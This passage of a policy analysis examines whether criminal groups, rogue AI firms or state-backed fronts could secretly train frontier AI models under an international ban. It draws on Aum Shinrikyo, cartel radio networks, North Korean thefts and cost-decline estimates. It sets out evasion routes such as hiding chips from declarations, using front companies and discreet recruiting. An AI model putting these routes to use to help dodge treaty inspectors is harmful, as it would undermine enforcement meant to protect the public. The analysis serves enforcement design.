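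Attackers could also hit the wrong building. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, on disputed evidence linking it to nerve gas. From above, a legal bitcoin mine with 28 megawatts of cooling could look much like a covert training site, so a cautious government would want evidence from inside the building before attacking.

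## Finding and keeping people who can do the work

A group that loses its chips in a raid can try to buy more from a dealer, but it can't buy a working research team that way. Nearly everyone who has run a large training project has a legal job. Rogue firms start with a team, but the other groups considered here have never employed anyone with that experience.

### What the team has to do

The work starts with collecting trillions of words, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. Researchers run small experiments to choose the model's design and settings. Engineers split the model across the chips so that no chip waits long for the others, then keep the run going when hardware breaks. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.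 At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 300 chips would stop only about once a week, so a small run is much easier to keep going.

Some faults don't stop the run. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training, summarised a discussion in which OpenAI staff described one such fault from training GPT-4.5. A rare bug in a routine that adds up numbers had produced wrong results without causing a crash, and the engineers needed a lot of effort to find it. Someone first had to suspect a problem, and people learn to do that mostly by watching other runs fail.

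Much of the rest is in published papers and free software, and repeating work takes fewer people than doing it the first time. According to the same summary, OpenAI could use the system built for GPT-4.5 to retrain GPT-4 with a far smaller team. But the people on that team would have done it before and would be using OpenAI's own tools.

### How many people could do it, and what they cost

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small developer. Its engineers report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that they trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, and argue that designing software and hardware together lets smaller teams compete. The model's technical report credits about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that he hired mainly recent graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years into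 their careers.

The number of people a criminal group could recruit depends on who is counted. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI gives a range from thousands, if only technical staff at the leading companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer and chip company employee does. He thinks tens of thousands is reasonable. DeepSeek's hiring suggests that many talented people outside this pool could learn the work in a year or two. However, they would need someone to teach them, and DeepSeek's recruits could also talk to friends at other companies and read other groups' papers.

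The richer cartels and scam syndicates could afford to pay 200 people five times what MiniMax pays its staff. MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025 and spent $48 million on staff over nine months, or roughly $165,000 a year each. At that rate, 200 people would cost $33 million a year, or $165 million if a covert group paid five times as much to make up for the risk of prison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million to move, but such offers go to very few people.

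### Recruiting for a crime

A ban would make the job illegal as well as dangerous. Scher expects most people and companies to obey, as they usually do when the law threatens serious punishment, and investors to leave the field. He estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. This is an informed guess, not derived from data or a model, and he calls it speculative. He says the figure depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

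If the pool is 20,000 people, the guess implies that the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 would carry on. Two hundred would be just enough to staff one team the size of DeepSeek's. Many would presumably work for secret state projects or alone. Scher worries mainly about covert government programmes, established AI companies and rogue academics, and doesn't list criminal syndicates among the main threats. If researchers now duplicate much of each other's work, though, a tenth of the effort could produce more than a tenth of the results.

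The recruiter's own risk is easier to work out. Suppose a group needs 20 experts, one in 20 of the people it approaches accepts, and one in 100 reports the offer. It would have to approach about 400 people, and the chance that none of them reported it would be 0.99^400, or about 2%. Real recruiters would reduce this risk by asking friends of friends, or by hiring through a front company that hid the purpose of the work. But an engineer asked to run thousands of unregistered chips would soon guess the purpose.

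Governments could make it harder for these groups to recruit and keep experts. Scher suggests sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters, so that experts could not be sure who was offering them a job. He also suggests rewarding informers, as an American programme does for people who report financial crimes. That programme pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for an informer's family might matter more than money to someone who worked for a cartel.

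A strict ban would also end a lot of careers and leave some people angry or short of money. Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed and its weapons scientists stopped getting paid. From 1994, a centre in Moscow funded mainly by the United States, the European Union and Japan paid many of them to do civilian research. Under MIRI's draft treaty, companies could still run and sell existing models, so AI researchers would have better prospects than the Soviet scientists did.

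### Aum Shinrikyo

At least one non-state group, Aum Shinrikyo, tried to hire those Soviet scientists. The Japanese sect, which carried out the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, looked for Russian chemical weapons engineers in the autumn of 1994 but failed to recruit any (Olson 1999, *Aum Shinrikyo*). It is the best-documented case of a rich private organisation attempting secret, difficult science.

Aum had plenty of money. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports Japanese government estimates that the sect had about $1 billion in assets, and one of its leaders put its net worth at $1.5 billion. Members handed over their possessions, and some paid $10,000 a month for headgear meant to match their brain waves to those of the leader, Shoko Asahara. The sect also ran a chain of computer shops. Japanese press reports, citing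 police, said that its computer business had paid a Taiwanese supplier about $300 million over three years. A similar business would give a modern sect a good excuse to import hardware, at least before a ban.

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, many of them young graduates. Its science ministry reportedly had over 300 people, led by a physicist who had done research at Kobe Steel. The chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum's laboratories were better than his university's. The sect also targeted employees of companies whose technology it wanted, and its followers broke into the offices of the electronics company NEC to look for laser research. One senior member, Fumihiro Joyu, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Aum had him run its Russian branch and later made him its spokesman.

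Aum's results were very uneven. Its chemists made sarin, a nerve gas, which killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 12 in Tokyo the next year, by Olson's count. Nearly 3,800 were injured in Tokyo. But by the time of the Tokyo attack, the factory meant to make thousands of kilograms a year had been out of use since an accident the previous summer. The biological programme ran on and off from 1990 to 1995 and caused no known human casualties. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

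In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls the failure of the sect's biological weapons program "over determined", meaning that any one of several problems would have been enough to cause it. The man in charge had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. The sect moved to large-scale production without evidence that its product worked. It avoided normal suppliers because it feared that police could trace the purchases. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land deal, the others assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about.

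Poor leadership also held Aum back. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantasy, ideology and capricious leaders for the trouble it had with its chemical and nuclear projects. Members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for plans of an earthquake machine, and the sect bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. Devotion brings in skilled people who will work for years for little pay, which a cartel can't easily match, but it also makes them slow to tell the leader that his idea is bad.

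Devotion did not always keep Aum's members loyal. Aum killed one member who tried to leave and tortured others who ran away. About a dozen insiders carried out most of the crimes, which made it very hard for them to quit. Even so, just before the subway attack, a member assigned to prepare a biological attack quietly left out the agent.

How far Aum's record applies to AI depends partly on why its chemists did better than its biologists. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the sect, argued that trained chemists can follow a recipe but that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Other scholars doubt that the two sciences differ so sharply. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites work arguing that all research, and even using a bread machine, depends on unwritten knowledge.

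Training a small AI model is more like Aum's chemical work, as Danzig describes it, than its biological work. The methods are public, mistakes hurt nobody, and the team can test the result the same day. A very large run has more undocumented faults, and each attempt is too expensive to repeat often. An AI project would therefore probably go better than Aum's biological work at first, then run into similar problems as it grew.

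Aum also had an easier time with the authorities than an illegal AI project could expect. Japanese law strongly protected religious groups. In 1993, police took samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell, but didn't test them until after the subway attack. But Aum was also unusually badly run. Gary Ackerman directed a comparison of engineering projects by armed and criminal groups for START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. He concluded that at least some of these groups had achieved impressive feats while security forces hunted them.

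### Kidnapped engineers

The Mexican cartel Los Zetas had an encrypted radio network that ran from Texas to Guatemala and survived for six years (Halverson 2016, *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development*). Its main builder was Jose Luis Del Toro Estrada, who owned a small radio shop in Texas. Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico* reports that he led his own team of specialists and that the network probably cost tens of millions of dollars. He seems to have worked willingly. After American agents arrested him in 2008, he told them how the system worked, and Mexican forces later seized 167 antennas and 155 signal boosters in a single operation.

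Soon after Del Toro Estrada's arrest, communications workers began to disappear. In June 2009, gunmen abducted nine Nextel technicians from a hotel in Nuevo Laredo, and at least 27 other engineers and specialists vanished in the following years. Vice reports a total of nearly 40 since 2008. Many people suspect that cartels forced them to maintain the network, but the evidence is circumstantial, because almost nothing is known about what happened to them.

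If the suspicion is right, coercion helped to keep the system running after a willing expert had designed it. The work was also fairly easy to supervise, since a cartel boss could test a radio by talking into it. An analyst quoted in a report carried by the public radio station KCUR (2011) said such networks are relatively simple and often use equipment anyone can buy.

A group that kidnapped AI researchers would struggle to tell whether they were training a model properly. A captive could sabotage the run by choosing slightly worse data or a bad setting, then blame the disappointing result on bad luck, often believably. The group would need a loyal expert to check the work, and that expert could do much of it without the captives. Governments enforcing a ban would also certainly investigate if several well-known AI researchers disappeared in one year.

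States have had more success with captive experts. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner, working with other imprisoned engineers. But the Soviet police could hold hundreds of specialists openly for years, offer them freedom as a reward, and judge their work by whether the plane flew.

### Working in isolation

Some supporters of a ban would be glad to see AI research go underground. They argue that the research advances through discoveries that build on earlier ones. Today a researcher who makes progress tells thousands of others, directly or through a product they can study. A secret team would keep its discovery to itself, so every other team would have to make the same discovery before going further. A secret team also couldn't raise money from investors or by selling its models.

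The history of DeepSeek-V3 supports this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 improvements in training methods used in the model. DeepSeek developed five of them, and outsiders developed the other 12. Barnett, who works at MIRI, adds that developers tend to cite their own work more readily than others', so the outside share may be larger.

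But the same paper shows that a small team could do a lot with little hardware. Barnett examined 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated how much computing power the experiments in each original paper used. About half would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

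The most famous example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors at Google used one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Barnett estimates that the experiments in their 2017 paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. One H100 running at 40% utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours.

Barnett's figures leave out several costs:

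- They cover only published experiments, and most researchers try many ideas that fail.
- They leave out later work to check that a method still helps in larger models.
- They leave out the earlier research behind each innovation.
- They cover the main stage of training, but not later stages such as reinforcement learning.

A hidden team's biggest difficulty may be testing whether new methods work at scale. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. He also cites research showing that the benefits of several of the most important improvements depend on the size of the training run. A team with eight chips might find a dozen promising methods without knowing which few were worth using in a large run.

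The experiments have also been growing. Among papers that used a significant amount of computing, the total used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year. If those trends continued, developing the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. This growth may partly reflect habit, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save them. Barnett thinks that under a strict limit they would look for methods that take less computing to develop and are more useful to people with little hardware, which is what an illegal developer would want.

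Barnett's result therefore weakens the case for using chip limits to stop research, but it doesn't refute the argument about isolation. He measured how much computing each success took, not how many people had to try before one succeeded. The 36 innovations are what remained after a large open community tested thousands of published ideas and dropped most of them. Twenty people in hiding could have enough computing to run many of the same experiments, but they would have to be very lucky to pick the ones that work.

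Underground teams might not be completely isolated, because they could still read published work. Scher notes that some researchers might openly defy a ban and post their findings online, for example out of ideology. Those posts would help secret teams but also give investigators leads. A small team might also discover an entirely different kind of AI that needed far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues say such a discovery would probably force governments to revise the treaty and could make it much harder to enforce.

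### Whether AI could replace the missing staff

All of this assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Writing code is only part of the job, but Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

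Staff at other companies see the same trend. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying those companies were close to fully automating AI research. They wanted the American government to prepare to coordinate with other countries on the pace of that research.

The main benefit of using AI to do some of the work would be that a criminal group could trust fewer people. Suppose each team member has a 0.5% chance of informing in any year. A team of 200 would then have an 87% chance of producing at least one informer within two years, compared with 18% for a team of 20. AI could also supply some of the experience the group lacked, by explaining error messages or suggesting why a training run had gone wrong.

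The group would first need a model good enough to do this. It could try to rent one under a false name, but a company can see what customers ask its models to do. Scher suggests that inspectors under a ban should look for prohibited research in these requests, and that governments should stop models capable of AI research from spreading. An open-weight model on the group's own chips would avoid this monitoring. The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones, and Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. So whether criminals had a model capable of AI research could depend on which year the ban on releasing new models began.

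A group with such a model could run a few copies on one or two servers, but running hundreds around the clock would take chips away from the experiments the copies were meant to plan. The group would still need people to install servers, replace broken parts and deal with suppliers. It would also need someone who could judge the AI's work, which a leader like Asahara would probably have accepted without question.

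## Rogue firms and groups protected by a state

An AI company that ignored a ban would already have everything that a cartel or sect would have to find. Its staff have trained large models together and remember what went wrong. Its chips are running in a building with enough power and cooling. It also has unpublished methods, data it paid experts to write, and the weights of its newest model, so it could improve that model instead of starting from scratch.

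A rogue firm could also work very quickly. A data centre like Amazon's in New Carlisle, with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about an hour. It could repeat the largest known training run in three weeks. Real runs would take longer, because small ones don't spread efficiently over so many chips. But a government that waited for evidence of a violation before organising a raid could easily arrive too late. A ban therefore has to stop companies before they start training, either by keeping inspectors in the data centre or by keeping the chips switched off.

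### What a company would lose

If the company openly defied the ban, it would lose most of these advantages within days. The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic would have to cut them off. Google owns its chips, but they are in large buildings that are easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut power to every chip in a site from a single point.

The company would also lose outside investment, since no pension fund would buy shares in a criminal project. It would give up a large legal income from its existing models, a loss that a ransomware gang wouldn't face.

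The employees joined a legal business, and most could find other work. If 5% of a company's 4,000 staff were willing to carry on illegally, they would form a team of 200, about as many people as DeepSeek credited for its V3 model, but the other 3,800 would know their names. Scher and Thiergart think only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chipmaking, few enough for the authorities to check on individually. Even if the true number is in the tens of thousands, payroll records would identify the most important people.

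Inspectors would also know about the company from the first day. Under the measures Scher describes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI developers would have to declare themselves and accept full-time auditors, much as American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. AI systems would screen their code for forbidden research. Five or more employees from different divisions might have to sign regular statements that no such research was taking place, though Scher admits that this would not stop a highly competent cheat.

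A company is therefore more likely to cheat secretly than to defy a ban openly. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Some of its engineers knew, but the company got away with it for years, until outside researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

An AI company could try something similar by leaving chips out of its declaration. If it owned two million H100-equivalents and hid 1% of them, it would have 20,000, enough to repeat the largest known training run if they ran for two years. The company would need a secret building to house the chips, and the manufacturer's sales records might reveal that they were missing from the declaration. But unlike a cartel, it would already know how to train a frontier model.

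The company could also test new methods on a small hidden cluster, then use them in an approved training run on its declared chips. Scher wants inspectors to review the code of approved runs for unpublished methods. That would keep the company's discoveries off the biggest clusters, but it wouldn't prevent training on hidden chips.

### Moving abroad

If some countries stayed outside the ban, a company could move to one of them. Its staff would then break no local law, and it could advertise for more staff. It would still need chips, which come from countries that would probably have joined the ban.

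A strong home government can still constrain a company that has moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI system that carries out tasks such as market analysis and travel planning, was one of several Chinese companies that moved their headquarters to Singapore. The Chinese government still blocked its sale to the American company Meta. The Spectator Australia reports that the authorities did not say which law the deal violated, and that their decision effectively ended "Singapore washing", in which Chinese companies relocate partly to seem less Chinese. Founders who have family, staff or property at home can't easily ignore such a government.

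The cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how long a company can last by moving around. Its founders started it in China in 2017, soon left for Japan, and later said it had no headquarters. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. American prosecutors had leverage over Binance because it wanted American customers and access to dollars, but it still had six years to become the largest exchange in the world. That is three times as long as the slow version of the largest run would take, and an AI developer that planned to use its model itself would need fewer customers than Binance did.

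### Companies that work for a government

A front company looks like a private business but takes orders from a government. It can buy chips as an ordinary customer while the government supplies money, intelligence and protection. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group under its own chief to help Chinese companies acquire advanced chips, including by smuggling. The group, which has no equivalent among cartels, also gathers intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains.

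Outsiders often can't tell which companies are fronts. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing chips came up earlier, is a disputed case. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that three chairmen in the House of Representatives described one of its executives as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, and that China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Company records can help show who owns a company, though not necessarily who controls it. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used them to map the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer under American scrutiny.

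Government support is also weak evidence, by itself, that a developer would break a ban. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that state policy and capital back the worldwide distribution of Chinese open-weight models. The developers of these models are therefore part of a national strategy, but they would have no obvious reason to break a treaty that their government had signed and meant to keep.

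The remedy depends on whether the company's government is behind it. Police can deal with a company that defies its own government, but if the government backs the company, that state is cheating on the ban and other countries have to put pressure on it. Current enforcement is not very reassuring in either case. Prokerala reports that the Trump administration has disbanded a joint strike force of the Justice and Commerce departments that fought technology theft, while spies from several countries, including Russia and Persian Gulf states, are targeting AI companies more aggressively.

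### The violators that designers plan for

Scher's paper addresses three main kinds of violator. Secret government projects would have excellent security and possibly data centres unknown to inspectors. Established developers, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, are very good at building AI, but they are known to inspectors and generally obey the law. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources might keep developing AI for ideological reasons. Scher expects any progress they make to come either slowly, through contributions from many people, or from discovering a new approach to AI.

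Scher doesn't explain why cartels and terrorist groups are missing from this list. The omission makes sense because his subject is research more than training. A cartel's strengths are money and smuggling, which don't produce better methods. A cartel that wanted to do research would have to hire people from the categories he does list, so stings, rewards for informers and intelligence work aimed at those people would also catch the cartel.

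Criminals could still make a rogue academic more dangerous. An academic with eight chips is a minor threat, but a syndicate's money could buy several hundred. Criminals are also better than academics at frightening witnesses and bribing inspectors, and much of Scher's scheme depends on witnesses and inspectors being honest.

The omission could become riskier once AI systems can do the research, because a project would then need only chips, as Scher points out. If a sufficiently capable model spread before a ban, a list of likely violators based on who understands AI would leave out people who lack that expertise but could buy the hardware.

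### How much a government could hide

The AI Futures Project estimated with 80% confidence that, in its scenario, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power out of the 2029 deal before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating. The group assumed that China ran a competent effort and began diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the American government carried out Plan A's policies competently.

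In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as companies had sold by the end of 2025. The range is therefore 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The planners' median was at one point 1.5 million, before allowing for detection. In the branch where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total, which is enough to repeat the largest known training run in a month.

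Even so, the planners expect the project to be slow. One of them explains in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Inspectors' monitoring would also make it hard to use the best legal models for its research. He gives such a project around a 10% chance of secretly building AI better than top human experts before 2040. He thinks the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or weakening badly by then, so the planners worry more about politics than about hidden chips.

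Scott Alexander similarly writes in *Introducing Plan A* that a government that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an AI that could rapidly improve itself. All these figures come from the planners' own model. The planners say that they remain very uncertain and that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects. The results depend on how quickly better methods reach the secret project. Plan A makes research public, so the planners want progress to come mainly from adding chips, which don't spread as easily as ideas.

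A group without a government would lack most of what makes the Chinese figures possible. A government can order importers, customs officers and power companies to keep false records. It can assign engineers to the project and stop the local police from asking questions. It also helps write the treaty, so it knows in advance what inspectors may look at. The AI Futures Project even considers a secret Chinese site under a hydroelectric dam. A cartel would have to bribe or threaten someone for each kind of help, and any of those people could later talk.

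A private group could not afford to copy this project. At the earlier price of $50,000 each, 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost $25 billion, more than any group in the earlier comparison could pay. One reader of Plan A doubted that either superpower would cheat and couldn't see who else could attempt a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips.

Smaller projects remain possible. If a very capable syndicate could hide a hundredth as much computing hardware as the Chinese government (the fraction is a guess), it would have between 2,000 and 28,000 H100-equivalents. With 2,000, it could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about five months, and with 28,000 it could repeat the largest known run in about 17 months.

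### North Korean thefts

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that North Korea's thefts in 2025 totaled about $2 billion. That is nearly twice the most that a large Mexican cartel could invest in a year, according to the earlier estimates.

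The thieves also kept most of the money. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that exchanges and investigators had frozen only about 4% of it, and that more than a quarter was no longer traceable. The Prince Group network, by contrast, lost its hoard to the American government. North Korea's hackers work from North Korea, or sometimes from China and Russia, where American police can't arrest them. The state that employs them also has no legal business abroad that new sanctions could ruin.

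The Bybit money would have bought 30,000 H100-equivalents at the earlier price, or 15,000 at twice that price, which some smugglers charge. A site with 20,000 would need 28 megawatts, about 1% of North Korea's average electricity output by outside estimates. The country would have more trouble getting the chips across its borders than powering them, and the regime would have to take the money from its weapons programmes, which already depend partly on stolen cryptocurrency.

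North Korea could also get some expertise from abroad. Thousands of its programmers work remotely for foreign companies under false identities. In 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. Ordinary programming jobs wouldn't teach them to run a large training project, but the scheme shows that the regime can get its people hired by companies that think they have vetted them.

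These hackers are a poor example of a non-state group, though. They work for North Korean military intelligence, and the state decides how to spend what they steal. If they trained a large model, it would be a government project funded by crime. Private criminals do help launder the money. The US Treasury found that Huione Group, the Cambodian company behind the marketplace described earlier, had laundered at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. A criminal syndicate could similarly buy chips for the government.

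### How long protection lasts

Chen Zhi, the Prince Group's chairman, had advised two Cambodian prime ministers. His network, which allegedly paid officials for protection, operated for about a decade. But in January 2026, less than three months after the American indictment became public, Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. The United States and China both wanted him, although they weren't working together, and Cambodia couldn't risk annoying both.

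China has been harsher in Myanmar. Criminal families in Laukkaing, a town near the Chinese border, ran scam compounds under the protection of a militia allied with Myanmar's army. In late 2023 Chinese police issued arrest warrants for members of the Ming family, and rebel groups attacked the area. Many observers thought China had tacitly approved the attack. The rebels captured the town in January 2024, about ten weeks after their offensive started. China executed 11 members of the Ming family's organisation two years later.

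Other compounds, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, lasted longer. Thailand cut off their electricity, fuel and internet in February 2025 under Chinese pressure, and local militias released about 7,000 people from them. But the operators switched to generators and satellite internet, and new buildings kept going up for months. The United States sanctioned one militia leader that May, and Myanmar's army began demolishing part of the best-known compound only in the autumn.

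A training site would be less resilient than these compounds, because it can't move its work to a few laptops in another town. The United States and China would also treat it as far more urgent than fraud. If they acted together, local protection might last weeks or months after they found the site. Protection would help more before then, because bribed officials don't report what they see, and a two-year project could finish before either government heard of it.

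A national government with nuclear weapons can hold out much longer. China voted for every round of United Nations sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017 but enforced them unevenly, and North Korea kept its weapons and built more. Russia has sheltered ransomware gangs from American police for years. It arrested members of one gang, REvil, in January 2022 at the request of the United States, but cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

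Governments like these have more reason to take over an independent AI project than to protect it. A ransomware gang that steals from foreigners does Moscow little harm and is sometimes useful, but a gang with a dangerous AI model could threaten Moscow too. A syndicate that needed a protector strong enough to resist both superpowers would probably end up working for that protector.

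## How falling costs change the answer over time

The largest known training run costs about $700 million in rented chips, but an equally capable model will be cheaper to train in a few years. Researchers keep finding better methods and better data, so a developer can reach the same result with fewer operations. This is algorithmic progress. Chipmakers also sell more computing power per dollar each year, so each operation costs less. The two gains multiply:

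cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (a × h)^t

Here *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms and *h* is the yearly gain from hardware. If *a* is 3, a run that needs 300 chips this year will need 100 next year.

Suppose a group could spend $10 million on the final run. With experiments and staff in the earlier proportions, the whole project would cost roughly $60 million to $150 million, which a large cartel could pay. Rahman estimates that better algorithms have recently cut training costs by a factor of 3 a year, and better hardware by a factor of 1.37. At those rates, the $700 million run would cost $170 million after one year, $41 million after two and $10 million after three.

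For a ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, Rahman assumes gains of 1.5 and 1.06, based on correspondence with the treaty's drafters. The draft is meant to stop both kinds of progress, but he thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic. With those gains, the same fall in cost would take about nine years. If both kinds of progress did stop, the cost of the run would stay at $700 million.

The table gives the number of years until the run costs $10 million:

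| Yearly gain from algorithms | Hardware gain 1.37 | Hardware gain 1.06 | No hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| 1.2 | 8.5 | 17.7 | 23 |
| None | 13.5 | 73 | Never |

The date is most sensitive to changes in the algorithmic gain when the gain is small. Raising it from 3 to 6 would bring the date forward by only a year, but cutting it from 1.5 to 1.2 under a ban would push the date back by more than eight years. The date therefore depends more on how much research continues after a ban than on the pace of research before it.

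MIRI's staff have made two guesses about that, and they don't obviously agree. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher guessed that at most a tenth of the research effort would continue. If progress fell in proportion, a tenth of the effort would give a yearly gain of about 1.12, and the wait would be 25 years. Rahman's guess of 1.5 is 37% of the recent pace. Both can be right only if a tenth of the effort would produce more than a third of the recent progress, perhaps because AI systems would do much of the research.

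Criminals might not benefit from the hardware gain, because it is based on open-market prices, and a ban that tracked every chip could make illegal chips more expensive each year. A single doubling of the price would delay the group by six months at the recent rates and by 18 months at the slower ones.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The usual estimate is that the compute required for a given performance falls by a factor of 3 each year. It comes from a 2024 study, which found that this compute halved about every eight months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of 3 to 4 and remarks on how well they agree. But one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and another is based on the price of using open models, not the cost of training them.

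*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) took another approach, combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. It used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Its central estimate was that better algorithms bring a gain of a factor of 6 a year, but the three families gave factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range was 1 to 50. Across that range, and with the recent hardware gain included, the wait could be from one year to more than 13.

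A bigger problem for the formula is that the algorithmic gain may depend on the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period and found that these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Published estimates for other improvements added less than another 10-fold gain.

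They think most of the missing gain appears only in large runs. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they got a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

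Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped rich developers much more than small ones. But a criminal group that could afford 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would not be small by their standard, which is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for 2023. It could use the transformer and get nearly all of the benefit of that progress.

Researchers limited to small training runs may never notice future methods that help only in very large ones. Each improvement also reduces the compute a run needs, so the next scale-dependent method saves a smaller share of it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 75% in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

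Davidson doubts this distorts companies' own estimates much, because he thinks they compare methods every few months, before their runs have grown much. In his example, holding compute fixed lowers the yearly gain from about 3 to 2.5, which would add five months to the three-year wait. The effect could be larger under a ban that held compute down for a decade.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If they expected no more chips, they might look for methods that suit small runs instead. On this view, a limit on compute would slow progress at first, but by less than the record suggests.

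Two small-scale measurements suggest what such research might achieve. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used the records of a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as quickly as possible, and found a gain of about a factor of 1.6 a year with the data held fixed. Patel and Han also counted gains from better data, and their results work out at factors of about 1.5 a year from data and 1.2 from methods, or 1.9 together. They warn that careful data selection may help large models less.

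| Source of estimate | Yearly algorithmic gain | Years from $700 million to $10 million, with recent hardware gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, test scores | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 2.0 (1.0 to 13.5) |
| Rahman, recent rate | 3 | 3.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Patel and Han, small runs with better data | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, small runs with fixed data | 1.6 | 5.4 |

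Except for the ones based on test scores, these estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main stage of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute. These models cost more to run, but the savings in training would outweigh that for a group that wanted one capable model and had few users. Another such discovery would save the group more than a year and a half of waiting at recent rates of progress.

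### The acceleration in 2026

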